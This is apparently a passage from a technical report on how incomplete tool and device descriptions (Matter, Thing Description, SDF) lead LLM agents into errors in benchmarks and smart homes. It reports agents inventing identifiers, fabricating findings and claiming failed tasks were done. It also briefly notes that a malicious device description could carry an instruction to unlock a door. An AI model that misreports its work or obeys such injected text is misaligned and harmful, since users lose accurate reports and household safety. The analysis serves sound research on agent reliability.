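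*SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026), a benchmark from the company Railtown AI, is the cleanest test of whether leaving a fact out of a tool description causes errors. Huang wrote two descriptions for each of 20 tools, one that includes a particular rule about the tool and one that omits it. Nine of the rules are about what the result means, five are about how parameters depend on each other, four are about the form a value must take, and two are about other constraints on use. The tools, their parameters and the 344 tasks are the same with both descriptions.

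Huang picked rules that a competent engineer would not guess. An early candidate left out the rule that a search needs both a start date and an end date. The model managed without being told, evidently because it knew how such interfaces usually work, so Huang looked for more unusual rules.

Two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family attempted the tasks. When the rule was missing, the weaker one gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 sessions (60 percent), and the stronger one in 303 of 664 (46 percent). For about half of these wrong answers (54 percent for the weaker model), the log showed no rejected call, refusal or retry. The agent made a valid call, got a valid number, misunderstood it and reported it.

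Huang's main score divides the number of calls an agent made, plus 25 for every wrong answer, by the minimum number needed, so a perfect score is 1. In one run, the weaker model scored 13.35 with the rule missing and 1.20 with it restored, so a few words removed about 98 percent of the excess above 1. Wrong answers account for nearly all of the counted calls, so the score mostly measures errors, and in this run the missing text clearly caused them.

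The benchmark can't show how often real descriptions omit facts like these. As outside evidence, *SPRING-5* cites a finding from *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) that fewer than 12 percent of real tool documents state parameter constraints or when to select the tool. It also cites a 2020 study by Zhong, Meng and colleagues of 5,334 parameters subject to some rule, in nine software libraries. For 86.2 percent of those parameters, the rule was only in the code.

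Huang also compared automatic ways of repairing the descriptions, measuring how much of the gap between the weaker model's score with defective descriptions and a perfect score each method closed. Rewriting the text from the schema alone closed 1 percent of the gap. Trying out the tool and revising the text repeatedly closed 10 percent. A single rewrite by a model that had read all 172 training transcripts closed 33 percent. A related method that also used information about which answers were right closed 58 percent. With only 20 transcripts, the single rewrite closed 14 percent.

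The first method failed because rewording a description can't add a fact that isn't in the schema. Someone has to supply it, either from knowledge of the tool or from a record of what went wrong. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) gives supporting evidence from a production system, where one rewrite informed by actual cases of agents choosing the wrong skill achieved most of the available improvement. Failures are easy to record for a tool that looks up numbers, but recording them for a tool that deletes files or switches on heaters requires either a realistic test copy or some real accidents.

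Evaluations like these are noisy. When Huang scored the same description twice with the weaker model, the ratio between the scores fell between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95 percent of cases, and about one comparison in eight would have looked like an improvement. Hasan and colleagues' single-domain results rest on 19 to 55 tasks each, so small differences in those results deserve little weight.

Second, repairing one description can cause errors with another tool. A model rewrote the description of a document search tool and added, correctly, that the user must have permission for the region. Agents then sometimes called a neighboring tool that dealt with capabilities. These made up 1 to 11 of the roughly 400 calls in each test condition. Agents never did this in 2,064 sessions with the defective or hand-written descriptions.

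### When a strong model doesn't need the text

Huang's stronger model solved the tasks for four of the 20 tools almost perfectly without being told the missing rule, while the weaker model scored 4 to 18 times the ideal number of calls on the same four. Huang found the same pattern in other people's benchmarks. In a sample of 323 BFCL queries, the stronger model answered 62 percent correctly from the documentation as published. A better description can improve little on those queries, so including them in an average hides any effect on the rest.

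A set of retail tools from another benchmark, τ-bench, had careful descriptions, and the agent needed no repairs with them. Deleting one remark about the format of order numbers, along with its example, worsened the agent's score from perfect to 17.4 times the ideal.

Huang concludes that better models leave the defects in real systems and remove only our ability to measure them. The defects do remain in the text, but an omission does no harm if the model reliably works out the missing rule. However, a tool's author rarely knows which models will use the description, and a model that works out four unusual rules out of 20 still gets many of the others wrong.

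### Success and foresight

All these experiments measure which tool an agent chose or whether it finished the task. MCP-Universe checks the format and content of the outcome, LeVine and colleagues compared a program's output with the correct value, and Huang used an answer key. Wang and colleagues measured how often agents chose a server. When they improved one description in a group of five equivalent servers, GPT-4o-mini chose that server 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. That result is useful to the server's author, but the experiment didn't test whether the agent understood what the call would do.

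The methods for improving descriptions have the same aim. The prompt in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* instructs a model to write text that helps an agent decide when to use a tool and generate valid parameters. It lists constraints, defaults and common validation failures as things to include, but does not mention side effects or reversibility. A description could therefore improve a great deal by this standard and still omit what the tool changes and whether the change can be undone.

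Scoring agents by task success can even penalize a description that helps them foresee harm. Suppose someone adds a sentence to the `set_power` description saying that nothing may cover the heater's grille. An agent that reads it and stops to ask whether a blanket is on the heater will not have warmed the room by six o'clock, so most benchmarks would record a failure and count the added sentence as a regression. An agent that switches the heater on under a blanket would pass if the benchmark checked only the room's temperature. A test of foresight would have to ask the agent what a call will change before the agent makes it, or include tasks where the quickest way to finish causes damage.

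## Parameters whose meaning is not explained

Suppose the heater from the first section had another tool, `run_for(device_id, duration)`, with a schema that requires `duration` to be an integer. The user wants two minutes of heat, and the agent assumes `duration` is in seconds and sends 120. If it is in minutes, the heater runs for two hours. The call still satisfies the schema, and the server reports success.

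Similarly, a schema may require a string as the identifier for a room or machine, and the agent can supply one that matches no actual room or machine. The agent can also get numbered values wrong, since month 3 is March in a system that counts from 1 and April in one that counts from 0.

A stricter schema doesn't necessarily help. In the pilot by Sigdel and Baral, formal schemas lowered the average number of malformed calls from 5.39 to 3.72, but the number of valid calls that were wrong for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The total hardly changed (from 6.3 to 6.8), so the schemas may have moved errors from one category to the other. The valid but wrong calls also include choosing the wrong tool and repeating a useless call. The model had only half a billion parameters and completed none of the 8 tasks in 276 scored runs.

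### A workstation called BOND-1

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. It had twelve tools for looking up production data, and their identifiers were plain strings. A user asked for "non-conformance trends for the bonding station", meaning reports of defects at the station that glues parts together. The agent then went wrong in four steps:

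1. It needed an identifier for the bonding station, and the tool's parameters did not list any.
2. It made up `BOND-1`, which looks like a code a factory might use.
3. The query ran and returned nothing, because the station's real identifier was `S4`.
4. The agent took the empty result to mean that there had been no defects, and reported that quality at the station was excellent.

The bonding station in fact had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. (Chethan also describes the agent citing excessive curing temperatures and charting types of failure. None of that could have come from an empty result, so the agent may have invented more than the identifier.)

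To measure how often this happens, Chethan put 72 ordinary questions to one model, Qwen3-32B, covering each of the twelve tools in six simulated industries. In one condition the identifiers were free text, and in the other the model had to choose them from a list. With free text, the model invented the identifier in 31 of the 72 calls (43 percent), using values such as `TABLET-PRESS-1` and `CNC-BAY-A`. Only 14 of the free-text calls returned correct results, compared with all 72 when the model chose from the list.

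The paper's figures for the remaining calls are inconsistent. The results table lists 27 empty results as a separate group, which brings the total to 72. According to the text, however, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced those empty results, which leaves 27 calls unexplained. The 43 percent is the same either way, but the share of questions that ended in a false all-clear is uncertain.

The list of identifiers came from a file that Chethan calls an ontology. Each industry has its own, roughly 700 lines long, with details including each station's identifier and name, the defects that can occur there and the certificates its operators need. Before a call reaches the database, the software looks up the identifier in this file. If the agent sends `BOND-1`, the software rejects the call and returns the valid identifiers, `S1` to `S6`, so the agent can retry with `S4`.

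The zero after the fix is partly guaranteed, because this check would stop any invented identifier. Chethan accepts that a plain list of allowed values would probably have prevented most of the invented identifiers. But an agent that knows only that the stations run from `S1` to `S6` still has to guess which one does the bonding. A wrong guess would be harder to notice than an invented identifier, because it returns another station's defects, which look normal. The experiment supplied the list and the meanings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Chethan also says that the 43 percent applies to one model and shouldn't be generalized.

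### No rows and no error

Commercial services behave in much the same way as the simulated factory. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly altered calls to a live people-search service. A search for the seniority level `vp` at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people, but the same search with `vice_president` returned none. When they wrote the company size as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the search returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter, so the server had evidently ignored the filter. The service reported all these calls as successful, and an agent is less likely to question 160,884 results than zero.

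The researchers tried 219 such alterations with 27 vendors. Excluding those the services interpreted correctly anyway, 44 of 61 failed silently where only prose described the constraint, and none of 111 did where the schema contained a constraint that a program could check. The second figure is unsurprising because all the calls went through a gateway run by Monid, a company with which the researchers are affiliated, and its validator raised 110 of the 111 errors. But a validator can enforce only what the schema contains, which is often very little. Of 721,320 parameters in public API documents, 7.5 percent had a list of allowed values and 15.2 percent had any checkable constraint. Some of the rest, such as search phrases, don't need one.

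Li and colleagues also tested how the wording of a description affects what models send. One parameter took a person's department, and its description gave a single example, "executive". The service accepted at least 17 other terms, including `it` but not `engineering`. Twelve models made 88 attempts at tasks that needed one of the undocumented terms, and all failed. When the researchers added the full list to the schema and changed nothing else, none of 89 attempts failed. For two other parameters, the original description already gave the accepted terms in prose, and models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts, so prose evidently works well enough if it is complete.

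A description that looks complete can cause a different error. One car-search service described a parameter as "Vehicle condition: used or new", although it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models sent `used` all 23 times and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. Undocumented values are mainly a problem when outsiders can't guess them. A parameter for languages had no documented values, but every model correctly sent codes such as `en`, because those codes are a public standard.

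These results complicate the common advice, given in Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools*, to consider adding example inputs for parameters that are sensitive to format. An example is a good way to show how to write a date, but when a parameter accepts only a fixed set of terms, a single example can lead the model to make up the others.

Ninety-four of the complete runs that Li and colleagues examined ended with an empty result. In 41 percent of these, the agent told the user that nothing matching existed, and in 12 percent it invented a figure. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Most answers included some hedge, but 26 of the 94 said without any hedge that no such people existed. Agents tried another value in 11 runs and never found one that worked. When looking for information security staff, they tried `security`, then `cybersecurity`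 and `infosec`, but the accepted term was `it`.

An agent can easily test an empty result by rerunning the query without the filter. If the count goes from zero to millions, the filter may be at fault. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a more formal rule, which has software label each piece of evidence as resolved, empty, failed or stale and forbids the agent to treat an empty or failed lookup as zero by default. Whether an empty result counts as a real negative depends on what the source covers. The labels alone would not catch `BOND-1`, because that lookup ran properly and matched nothing, so somebody also has to check that the station exists.

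Once a call has worked, agents rarely notice that a value was wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument in an agent's first call to a valid but wrong one, for instance requesting the weather for Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Where the altered call ran without errors, the error rate rose by 44.7 percentage points. The scoring counts any value that the agent doesn't correct as an error, so the rise mostly measures how seldom agents noticed the wrong value. Gurram planted the wrong values, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents choose them unprompted.

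### Minutes, months and priorities

A list of allowed values can prevent invented identifiers, but it does little to explain what numbers mean. If a task's priority is an integer from 1 to 4, the schema can state that range without showing whether 1 or 4 is the most urgent. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found both conventions across the API reference for the to-do application Todoist and two MCP servers for it. Numbered days of the week are also ambiguous, since Python's `weekday` function counts Monday as 0 while JavaScript's `getDay` counts Sunday as 0.

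The researchers built small calendar and task services, each in two versions that differed in one such convention. In the "incomplete documentation" condition, neither the tool definition nor the documentation explained what the number meant. Each service accepted every valid call with the same reply, whether or not it had stored what the user wanted. Six models attempted the tasks without having used the service before.

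| Parameter | Convention | Success | Opposite convention | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1 is highest | 49% | 4 is highest | 71% |
| Day of the week | 0 is Monday | 43% | 0 is Sunday | 86% |
| Month | 1 is January | 100% | 0 is January | 40% |
| Length of event | Minutes | 100% | Seconds | 17% |

The models clearly used the usual convention, at least for months and event lengths. Average success was 63 percent, but half of the tests used the less common version, and most real services presumably count months from 1. An agent that guesses will therefore usually be right in ordinary use, but it will make repeated errors with a service that follows an unusual convention.

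Two of these conventions were also tested with complete documentation, which explained what the numbers meant. Success rose from 60 to 97 percent for priorities and from 65 to 78 percent for weekdays. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tests used different numbers of tasks, but it is fairly direct evidence that the missing explanation caused errors. In all 16 remaining weekday failures, the agent had not consulted the documentation, which it had to search for separately.

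The agent could learn the convention by reading the stored entry, which showed the priority as "Highest" or the day as "Tuesday". Qwen3.8-Flash habitually read back what it had written and succeeded every time. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 85 percent of tasks, and the other four models in 43 to 52 percent. All six models had the same thin description, so much of the difference in errors came from whether the agent checked the stored entry.

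The study mainly examines agents that have used a service before. The user had explained the number in an earlier task, which the agent completed correctly. If the service still worked the same way, success on the next task was 100 percent. If the convention had changed without notice, success fell to 23 percent, compared with 63 percent for agents with no experience, which suggests that an outdated explanation can do more harm than a missing one. After a change, every agent's first call used the old meaning, and 92 percent of the failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

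### Checking what the call stored

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies for agents with out-of-date experience. Telling them to read the documentation made every agent search it, but when the documentation was incomplete, success rose only from 23 to 25 percent because the answer wasn't there. Telling them to read back the stored entry and correct any mismatch raised success to 69 percent with incomplete documentation, and from 46 to 91 percent with complete documentation. With incomplete documentation, agents that verified their work averaged 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 4.8 without the instruction.

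Alternatively, the service can return the stored entry in its reply to every write, so that the agent doesn't have to ask for it. The researchers tested this only with complete documentation, where it raised success from 45 to 79 percent, with 4.6 model calls per task. Some of those tests involved changes such as renamed fields. For the two changes in what a number means, success rose from 39 to 74 percent. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong entry and did not write again.

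These services were small and artificial, and the researchers did not preregister the tests with incomplete documentation as they did most of the others. A larger limitation for destructive calls is that, with both remedies, the agents usually made the wrong call first and then repaired it. A calendar entry can be corrected this way, but if an agent pays somebody 5,000 dollars instead of 5,000 cents, the stored record reveals the mistake only after the money is gone. The agent needs to know what such a parameter means before it makes the call. Xu and colleagues suggest putting the meaning in the schema itself, as a named value or a field description. Naming a parameter `duration_minutes` takes almost no effort and would have prevented the two-hour heater error.

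### The same actions in a different schema

An agent can also fail because of how a schema arranges information, even when nothing is missing. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote up to 32 versions of the schemas for 168 simulated tools, which control things like thermostats, door locks and calendars. A program translated calls from every version back into the same underlying actions, so any difference in success came from the schema. Nine open models attempted 2,748 tasks with all 32 versions, and two closed models attempted them with 13.

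In the original schema, `set_thermostat` takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. One variant merged all thirteen heating and cooling tools into a single tool called `execute`, with an added argument naming the operation. Merging each domain's tools lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points. Another variant replaced the single thermostat call with five calls, which opened a transaction, wrote the three values separately and committed them. Several older models almost never completed this sequence. Success ranged from zero to 97 percent depending on the schema and the model. The success rates of the closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points.

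Deleting every description, by contrast, made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B scored 77 percent with descriptions and 78 percent without. Liu and colleagues kept the names and the lists of allowed values, which about two thirds of all arguments had, so the model could still see that `mode` might be heat, cool, auto, eco or off. The requests also contained nearly every value the agent needed. For example, `temperature` is an integer with no unit, but the agent only had to copy the number from the request, so the test would not reveal confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This may explain why the result differs from the experiment in which GPT-4o lost about half its successes when LeVine and colleagues cut its tool descriptions. Descriptions seem to be dispensable when the names, the lists and the request already make the meaning clear.

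The results on merging also conflict somewhat with the advice in Anthropic's guide to combine related operations, such as creating, reviewing and merging a code change, into one tool with an `action` parameter. The conflict may be small in practice. The newest open models lost less than 7 points with the simplest merged form, and merging related tools lowered scores less than merging unrelated ones. However, all the models did 19 to 73 points worse when a fully merged tool took its arguments in one shared object.

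It is hard to tell from reading a schema how much trouble it will cause. Liu and colleagues found that simple test instructions generated from the schema predicted only moderately well which versions would be difficult for a model. Running about a hundred of the actual tasks ranked the versions nearly as well as running all 2,748.

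## What Matter and other device standards declare

A smart-home tool's schema usually wraps a description that the device supplies to its controller. If that description is thin, the tool's author has little to pass on. Matter uses one data model for all devices, so its fields show what an agent could find out about a lamp, an oven or a lock before operating it.

### How Matter describes a device

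Matter divides a device into *endpoints*, parts that a controller, such as a hub or a phone app, can address separately. Each endpoint has a *device type*, such as On/Off Light, which determines the clusters it must or may have. A cluster may contain events, which record things that have happened, in addition to its commands and attributes. A controller can change some of the attributes. In *Matter Data Model and device types*, a developer guide from the chip maker Nordic Semiconductor, `UnlockDoor` is a command and `DoorLockAlarm` is an event that records problems such as a jammed lock.

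The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) defines the device types as of version 1.4.2 (July 2025). These definitions have probably changed little since. Version 1.5 mainly added categories such as cameras and soil sensors. Matterbridge's *Matter 1.6.0*, a software project's list of changes between 1.5.1 and the current version (June 2026), lists no new device types and no revisions to lamps, smart plugs, door locks or cooktops.

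A simple lamp has an endpoint of type On/Off Light. Its On/Off cluster has an attribute, `OnOff`, that is true or false, and commands to turn the lamp on, off or toggle it. A dimmable lamp also has a brightness level from 1 to 254. The device type is the most useful part of this for an agent because it identifies the device as a lamp. The `set_power` entry lacks that fact, from which a language model can infer most of the rest.

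The specification's example oven has six endpoints: one for the oven as a whole, two for its upper and lower cabinets, one for the cooktop and two for the left and right cooking surfaces. Tags such as "Top" and "Bottom" distinguish the cabinets, so an agent asked to preheat the upper one doesn't have to guess which endpoint to use. The controller can read or set each cabinet's temperature unless local safety rules restrict remote access, but it can't check whether somebody has stored a plastic tray inside.

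A door lock has a much richer description. Matter.js, an open-source implementation of Matter, documents the lock's attributes as of version 1.5.1. They include whether the bolt is locked, unlocked or somewhere in between, whether the lock currently accepts remote commands, and how many seconds it waits before relocking itself. With a suitable sensor, the lock can also report whether the door is open. Without one, an agent may read the lock's state as "locked" when the bolt is out but the door is open.

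Some of these attributes are easy to misread. The relocking delay is in seconds, but the time the door has been open is in minutes. In the attribute that lists the lock's supported operating modes, a zero means the lock supports the mode and a one means it does not. The documentation includes a warning that this is the opposite of most similar attributes in Matter. An agent that sees only the numbers could make the kind of error that Xu and colleagues found with priorities and weekdays.

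### The safety information in Matter

The clearest safety rule in Matter applies to cooktops. The On/Off cluster has an optional feature called OffOnly, which Matter.js describes as meant for devices that regulations do not allow to be switched on remotely. A device with this feature must accept the "off" command and must not support "on" or "toggle". The Connectivity Standards Alliance makes the feature mandatory for cooktops and for each cooking surface, citing safety requirements. In some regions, a controller may only switch off a whole gas or conventional electric cooktop and read its temperature setting. Remote switch-off is intended for someone who has left home with the cooktop on.

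OffOnly protects the household whether or not the agent understands the fire risk, because the cooktop has no command for lighting the burner. The feature also works as a crude hazard label, since its presence indicates that the device should not be switched on remotely, though not why.

Locks have more elaborate protection. If `RequirePINForRemoteOperation` is true, a remote command to lock or unlock the door must include a PIN. Wrong PINs in unlock commands count toward the same limit as wrong codes at the keypad. At the limit, the lock shuts down for up to 255 seconds, so an agent that guesses PINs can stop residents from using theirs. Pigweed's *Add unbolt support to door lock cluster*, a change to Matter's software, shows a sample lock that allows three wrong codes and does not require a PIN for remote operation by default. The change also marks the unbolt command as "timed", so the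 controller must announce the command first, and the lock rejects it if it arrives too late.

A standard can also specify how long an effect lasts, as it does with locks. After an ordinary unlock command, the door stays unlocked until somebody locks it or the relocking delay runs out. Another command, which Matter.js also documents, includes its own timeout, after which the door relocks. An agent letting in a courier can therefore limit how long the door stays unlocked without having to send a second command.

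Several appliances report the progress of a job. A microwave must provide a countdown, and a dishwasher that completes its cycle must record an event. But a dishwasher or dryer that is off may return placeholder values for attributes it can't read. The specification recommends "Stopped" for the machine's state and "No Error" for its error status. An agent that reads "No Error" from a machine that is off therefore can't conclude that the machine has no faults. It can avoid this mistake by first checking whether the machine is on.

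Matter 1.6 added some safety information. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance, devices can now report their capabilities and operating limits in a standard way, and smoke alarms can report that someone has taken them off the ceiling. Matterbridge also lists a new optional temperature alarm for cabinets such as those in ovens and refrigerators.

Thermostats are protected in a different way. A controller can now send a thermostat a suggestion instead of a command, with a time limit and a reference to one of the thermostat's presets. The thermostat checks the suggestion against the user's preferences and current conditions, and returns a standard explanation if it doesn't follow it. For example, if someone has just turned the heating down by hand, the thermostat can ignore a suggestion to turn it up. The agent doesn't need to know about the manual change, because the same call is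 acceptable whether or not it happened. This is the second way of removing operational ambiguity in Wang's sense, and it doesn't require a better description of the thermostat. So far it exists only for thermostats, and a controller can presumably still send them direct commands.

### What Matter leaves out

Most of this information concerns who may operate a device, within what limits, and what state the device is in. The clusters that a lamp, an oven or a lock must have contain no field for the following:

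- heat given off to the surroundings, or noise
- the people a command affects, such as a child asleep next to the laundry room or a visitor without a key
- how long the effect lasts once the device has stopped, as when an oven stays hot after the agent switches it off
- what someone must check in the room first
- whether switching the device off undoes what switching it on did

A good model can supply some of this information itself, such as the fact that ovens stay hot and washing machines are noisy. It can also infer from the command names that "on" is safer to repeat than "toggle". But it can't supply the facts about the child or the plastic tray. Matter may eventually help with facts about people. Version 1.6 includes a provisional feature called Ambient Sensing, which Montenegro, Son and colleagues describe in *CSA Matter 1.6 Release* as providing context information about the home.

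Even the facts that Matter encodes reach an agent only if the software in between passes them on. Matter identifies an on/off light by the device type `0x0100` and its On/Off cluster by `0x0006`, and the explanations of these codes are in the specification, not in the device. If the hub's developer exposes every switchable device through one `set_power` tool, the agent never receives the device type. The description is then thin because the developer left that information out, so revising Matter wouldn't help.

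### A heater on a smart plug

The smart plug is the hardest case, because no choice by its maker or the hub's developer would supply the missing fact. Matter's name for it is On/Off Plug-in Unit, and the definition covers any device that powers whatever is plugged into it and can switch that power. The specification's requirements for its clusters are the same as for a lamp:

| Cluster | On/Off Light | On/Off Plug-in Unit | Door Lock |
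|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Required | Required | Required |
| Groups | Required | Required | Forbidden |
| Scenes Management | Required | Required | Forbidden |
| On/Off | Required | Required | Not listed |
| Level Control | Optional | Optional | Not listed |
| Door Lock | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

A controller uses groups and scenes to operate several devices at once. Matter forbids both for door locks, presumably so that a scene called "Good evening" can't unlock the front door, but it requires plugs to support them. The specification also recommends an optional cluster for plugs because it gives a more consistent experience when someone groups them with dimmable lights. If the living-room group includes a plug with a heater on it, turning on the group also turns on the heater.

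Matter does not allow a cooktop with its own connection to be switched on remotely, but an agent can switch on an old electric hotplate through a smart plug if the hotplate's knob was left on high. The plug's maker apparently can't prevent this with OffOnly, because plugs must support the Lighting feature, which Matter does not support together with OffOnly, according to a Nordic Semiconductor training exercise. Switching a plug off can also do harm if it powers a freezer.

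The plug's maker knows its maximum load but not what the buyer will connect to it. Four others could supply that fact:

The appliance could identify itself if it had its own network connection. Most plug-in heaters don't have one, and the Matter 1.4.2 device library has no device type for a portable electric heater. The closest match is a fan combined with a thermostat, which the specification mentions as a way to represent a fan heater.

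The owner knows what is on the plug and can name it "heater" in an app within seconds. That name becomes wrong if somebody moves the plug to a lamp. Putting a heater on a plug still named "lamp" is dangerous, because an agent would have more reason to switch the plug on than if it had only a code.

An installer is a better source for what a wall-mounted switch controls, because the load on a fixed circuit seldom changes. Matter has had a separate device type for mounted switches since version 1.4. Older mounted switches use the plug's device type, so a controller can't always distinguish a plug from a fixed circuit.

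The hub could infer what is plugged in from a plug that measures power. A draw of 8 watts suggests a lamp, and 2,000 watts suggests a heater, though it could also be a kettle. The measurement is available only after someone has switched the appliance on, and it may be out of date the next time the plug is used.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the owner to name the appliance and the hub to prompt for a new name when the measured power changes sharply. This would still miss the first use of a new heater, so either the agent has to ask what the appliance is or the heater needs built-in protection.

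### The same heater in the web and internet formats

The W3C, the main standards body for the web, publishes a format called the *Thing Description*, which presents a device as a set of properties to read, actions to request and events to receive. Unlike Matter, it has standard fields for two of the facts an agent needs about an action. An invented entry for the heater might include this:

```json
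"actions": {
  "switchOn": {
    "description": "Turn the heater on",
    "safe": false,
    "idempotent": true,
    "forms": [{ "href": "/actions/on" }]
  }
}
```

The `idempotent` field means much the same as in MCP. The name `safe` is misleading because it is a technical term that means roughly "read-only", or that the action changes no internal state. Switching on a lamp and switching on a heater therefore both count as unsafe. An action that plays a chime might count as safe because the device ends up in the same state, even if the sound wakes someone. Both fields are optional and default to false, so an author who ignores them produces the more cautious labels. They have the same weakness as MCP's hints, because they describe the action in general and not a particular call in a particular room.

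The *Semantic Definition Format* (SDF) comes from the IETF, which develops most of the internet's protocols. It also describes properties, actions and events. *Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments* (Jimenez, 2026), a July draft by an engineer at Ericsson, proposes using SDF for language-model agents that operate small, low-power devices. The draft is not a standard. Its sample description of a temperature sensor gives the value's type (a number), the unit (Celsius), the range (−20 to 85) and the room. That is more than many of the tools in the previous section offered. The unit has its own field, so an agent can't mistake Celsius for Fahrenheit unless it ignores that field.

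At startup, Jimenez's software collects these descriptions and puts a summary in the model's context, with one line per device. The line for a thermostat shows that the agent can set it from 0 to 35 degrees Celsius. In tests on simulated devices, the summary reduced invalid tool calls from roughly one in three to fewer than one in 20, though Jimenez doesn't report how many calls that involved. The figure also covers only invalid calls, so it would leave out a mistake such as setting a nursery to 35 degrees, which is within the allowed range.

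For that kind of error, the draft relies on the device and the user. It recommends that devices enforce their own safety limits, and it sorts actuators (the parts of a device that act on the world) into three tiers:

- *Autonomous*: lights, blinds, and thermostats within safe bounds, whose effects are limited and reversible. The agent may operate these without asking.
- *Confirmation-required*: locks, alarms and anything else whose effect is irreversible or bears on physical safety. The user must approve each action.
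- *Restricted*: devices that the agent can't use for the current request.

This is close to a set of hazard labels for household devices, and it rightly depends on an action's effect rather than the agent's confidence. Jimenez derives the tier from the device's description together with the policy of whoever runs the system. The sample SDF description contains no information about reversibility or danger, so for an unfamiliar device the tier depends mostly on the policy. A smart plug could belong in the first tier or the second, depending on what is plugged into it. Putting every plug in the second would be safe, but the user would have to approve even switching on a lamp.

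The draft also has the tool read a setting back after changing it and report the old, requested and observed values. Jimenez acknowledges that this confirms only that the device stored the value, not that the action was right.

### Describing the physics

Ramanathan and Mayer extended the Thing Description to include the physical quantity that an action changes and the energy supply it needs. In *Towards Achieving Adaptive Behaviour of Agents Through Physics-Infused Descriptions of Cyber-physical Devices*, they criticize an existing vocabulary for its `IncreaseTemperature` action. A program can match the action's name, but the definition identifies neither the quantity nor the energy supply.

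The sample radiator has one action, which opens a water valve. The description gives the quantity that the action changes directly (the flow of water into the radiator) and the consequence (the air temperature in the room rises in proportion). It also includes the address of a sensor that can confirm this, a precondition that the incoming water must be at least 80 degrees (presumably Celsius, though the sample gives no unit), and a link identifying the boiler that supplies the water.

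An agent that has to keep the room warm can search these entries for an action that affects the room's air temperature and find the radiator. It then reads that the radiator needs hot water, follows the link to the boiler, and coordinates with the agent in charge of the boiler. Nobody has to program the connection between the two devices in advance.

Ramanathan and Mayer tried this in a small office with a radiator, an electric heater, a humidifier, lamps and an exhaust fan. The agents adapted correctly to all four reported changes, which included adding a more efficient lamp and removing the central heating. This is a demonstration more than a test, because the researchers do not report how the agents would have done with ordinary Thing Descriptions. The agents also used formal queries and rules. A language model has already learned that opening a radiator valve warms a room, so it would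 gain less from that part of the description and more from local facts, such as which boiler feeds which radiator.

A side experiment suggests how much such knowledge helps an agent that learns by trial and error. A simple learning program managed to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise, after about 400 attempts. When the researchers joined two carts with a spring and damper, the program had still not succeeded after 8,000. With a basic model of the spring, it took about 1,200. Even a rough description of a physical connection can evidently save a lot of dangerous practice, though a kitchen is very different from a pair of carts.

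The two published descriptions cover only intended effects. The radiator's precondition is needed for the action to work, not for safety, and neither description mentions burns, fumes or noise. When the office lost its central heating, the heating agent correctly switched to the electric heater. If that heater's description followed the same pattern, it would not have prompted the agent to check for a blanket. The format could easily hold a second precondition about the space in front of the grille, but it would be useful only if a sensor or a person could confirm it, which is harder to arrange.

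### Reasons to keep a standard thin

The main argument for a short list of required fields is interoperability. A hub can control a lamp from a company whose products it has never controlled before because every On/Off Light has the same few clusters. Makers also can't invent their own device types, since a device must conform to an approved type to be certified, according to the Matter Handbook's *Supported Device Types*. Richer types are harder to support. Google warns developers that some combinations of device functions work less well than others, and names ovens as comparatively difficult. Device makers and platforms also adopt new features on their own timelines, as the Connectivity Standards Alliance acknowledges, so a required field for hazards could take years to reach most homes.

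Certification is probably an obstacle too. A laboratory can check OffOnly by sending an "on" command and confirming that the device rejects it. It can't check a statement about what will happen to a curtain this way, because the result depends on the curtain. Every additional claim that needs a physical test would raise the cost of a certificate, and the price of a cheap lamp or plug leaves little room for that cost.

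Makers also have a legal reason for caution. If a company declares a heater safe to start remotely, an injured customer can quote that promise in court, so it may seem safer to declare nothing and leave the warning in the manual. But this risk applies more to reassurances than to warnings. Heaters commonly carry a "do not cover" label already, and repeating it in machine-readable form would commit the maker to nothing new.

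Longer descriptions also carry a security risk. Jimenez points out that a malicious device could put an instruction to unlock the door in its description, which the agent would then read. Fixed fields with a few permitted values leave much less room for such instructions than free text does.

These are good reasons not to require a long account of consequences from every device, but weaker reasons for an agent to go without one. Jimenez's software expands the devices' compact data into readable text once, when it discovers them, and then stores the result. A hub could add information about heat, noise and hazards for each device type at the same step. Version 1.4.2 of Matter has about 60 types for household and similar devices, so one person could write a short paragraph on each in a few days, with no change to the standard or to any product. The paragraph on ovens would be useful in almost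 every kitchen, but the one on smart plugs could contain only advice to find out what is plugged in.

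## How agents perform when they operate smart homes

Repeating experiments in a real house is slow and expensive, so researchers have built simulated homes. Four recent benchmarks measure how often agents succeed at operating appliances in these homes. It is harder to tell how many of the agents' errors come from thin device descriptions, because the benchmarks' designers wanted to test other things.

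### Four simulated homes

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, modeled 17 types of device on Matter's clusters. Every tenth of a second, the simulator adds up what the running devices do to a room's temperature, humidity and air quality, and then moves each value slightly back toward its normal level:

```
x̃[n+1] = x[n] + Σ Δx_i[n]
x[n+1] = x̃[n+1] + α Δt (b − x̃[n+1])
```

Here x[n] is the value at step n, Δx_i[n] is the change device i causes in that step, Δt is the length of the step, b is the room's normal level and α sets how fast the room returns to that level. Two air conditioners therefore cool a room faster than one, and the cooling is gradual either way. The physics is rough, though. For example, with the default settings, and if α is a rate per second, a room loses 63 percent of its extra humidity within 100 seconds of the humidifier stopping.

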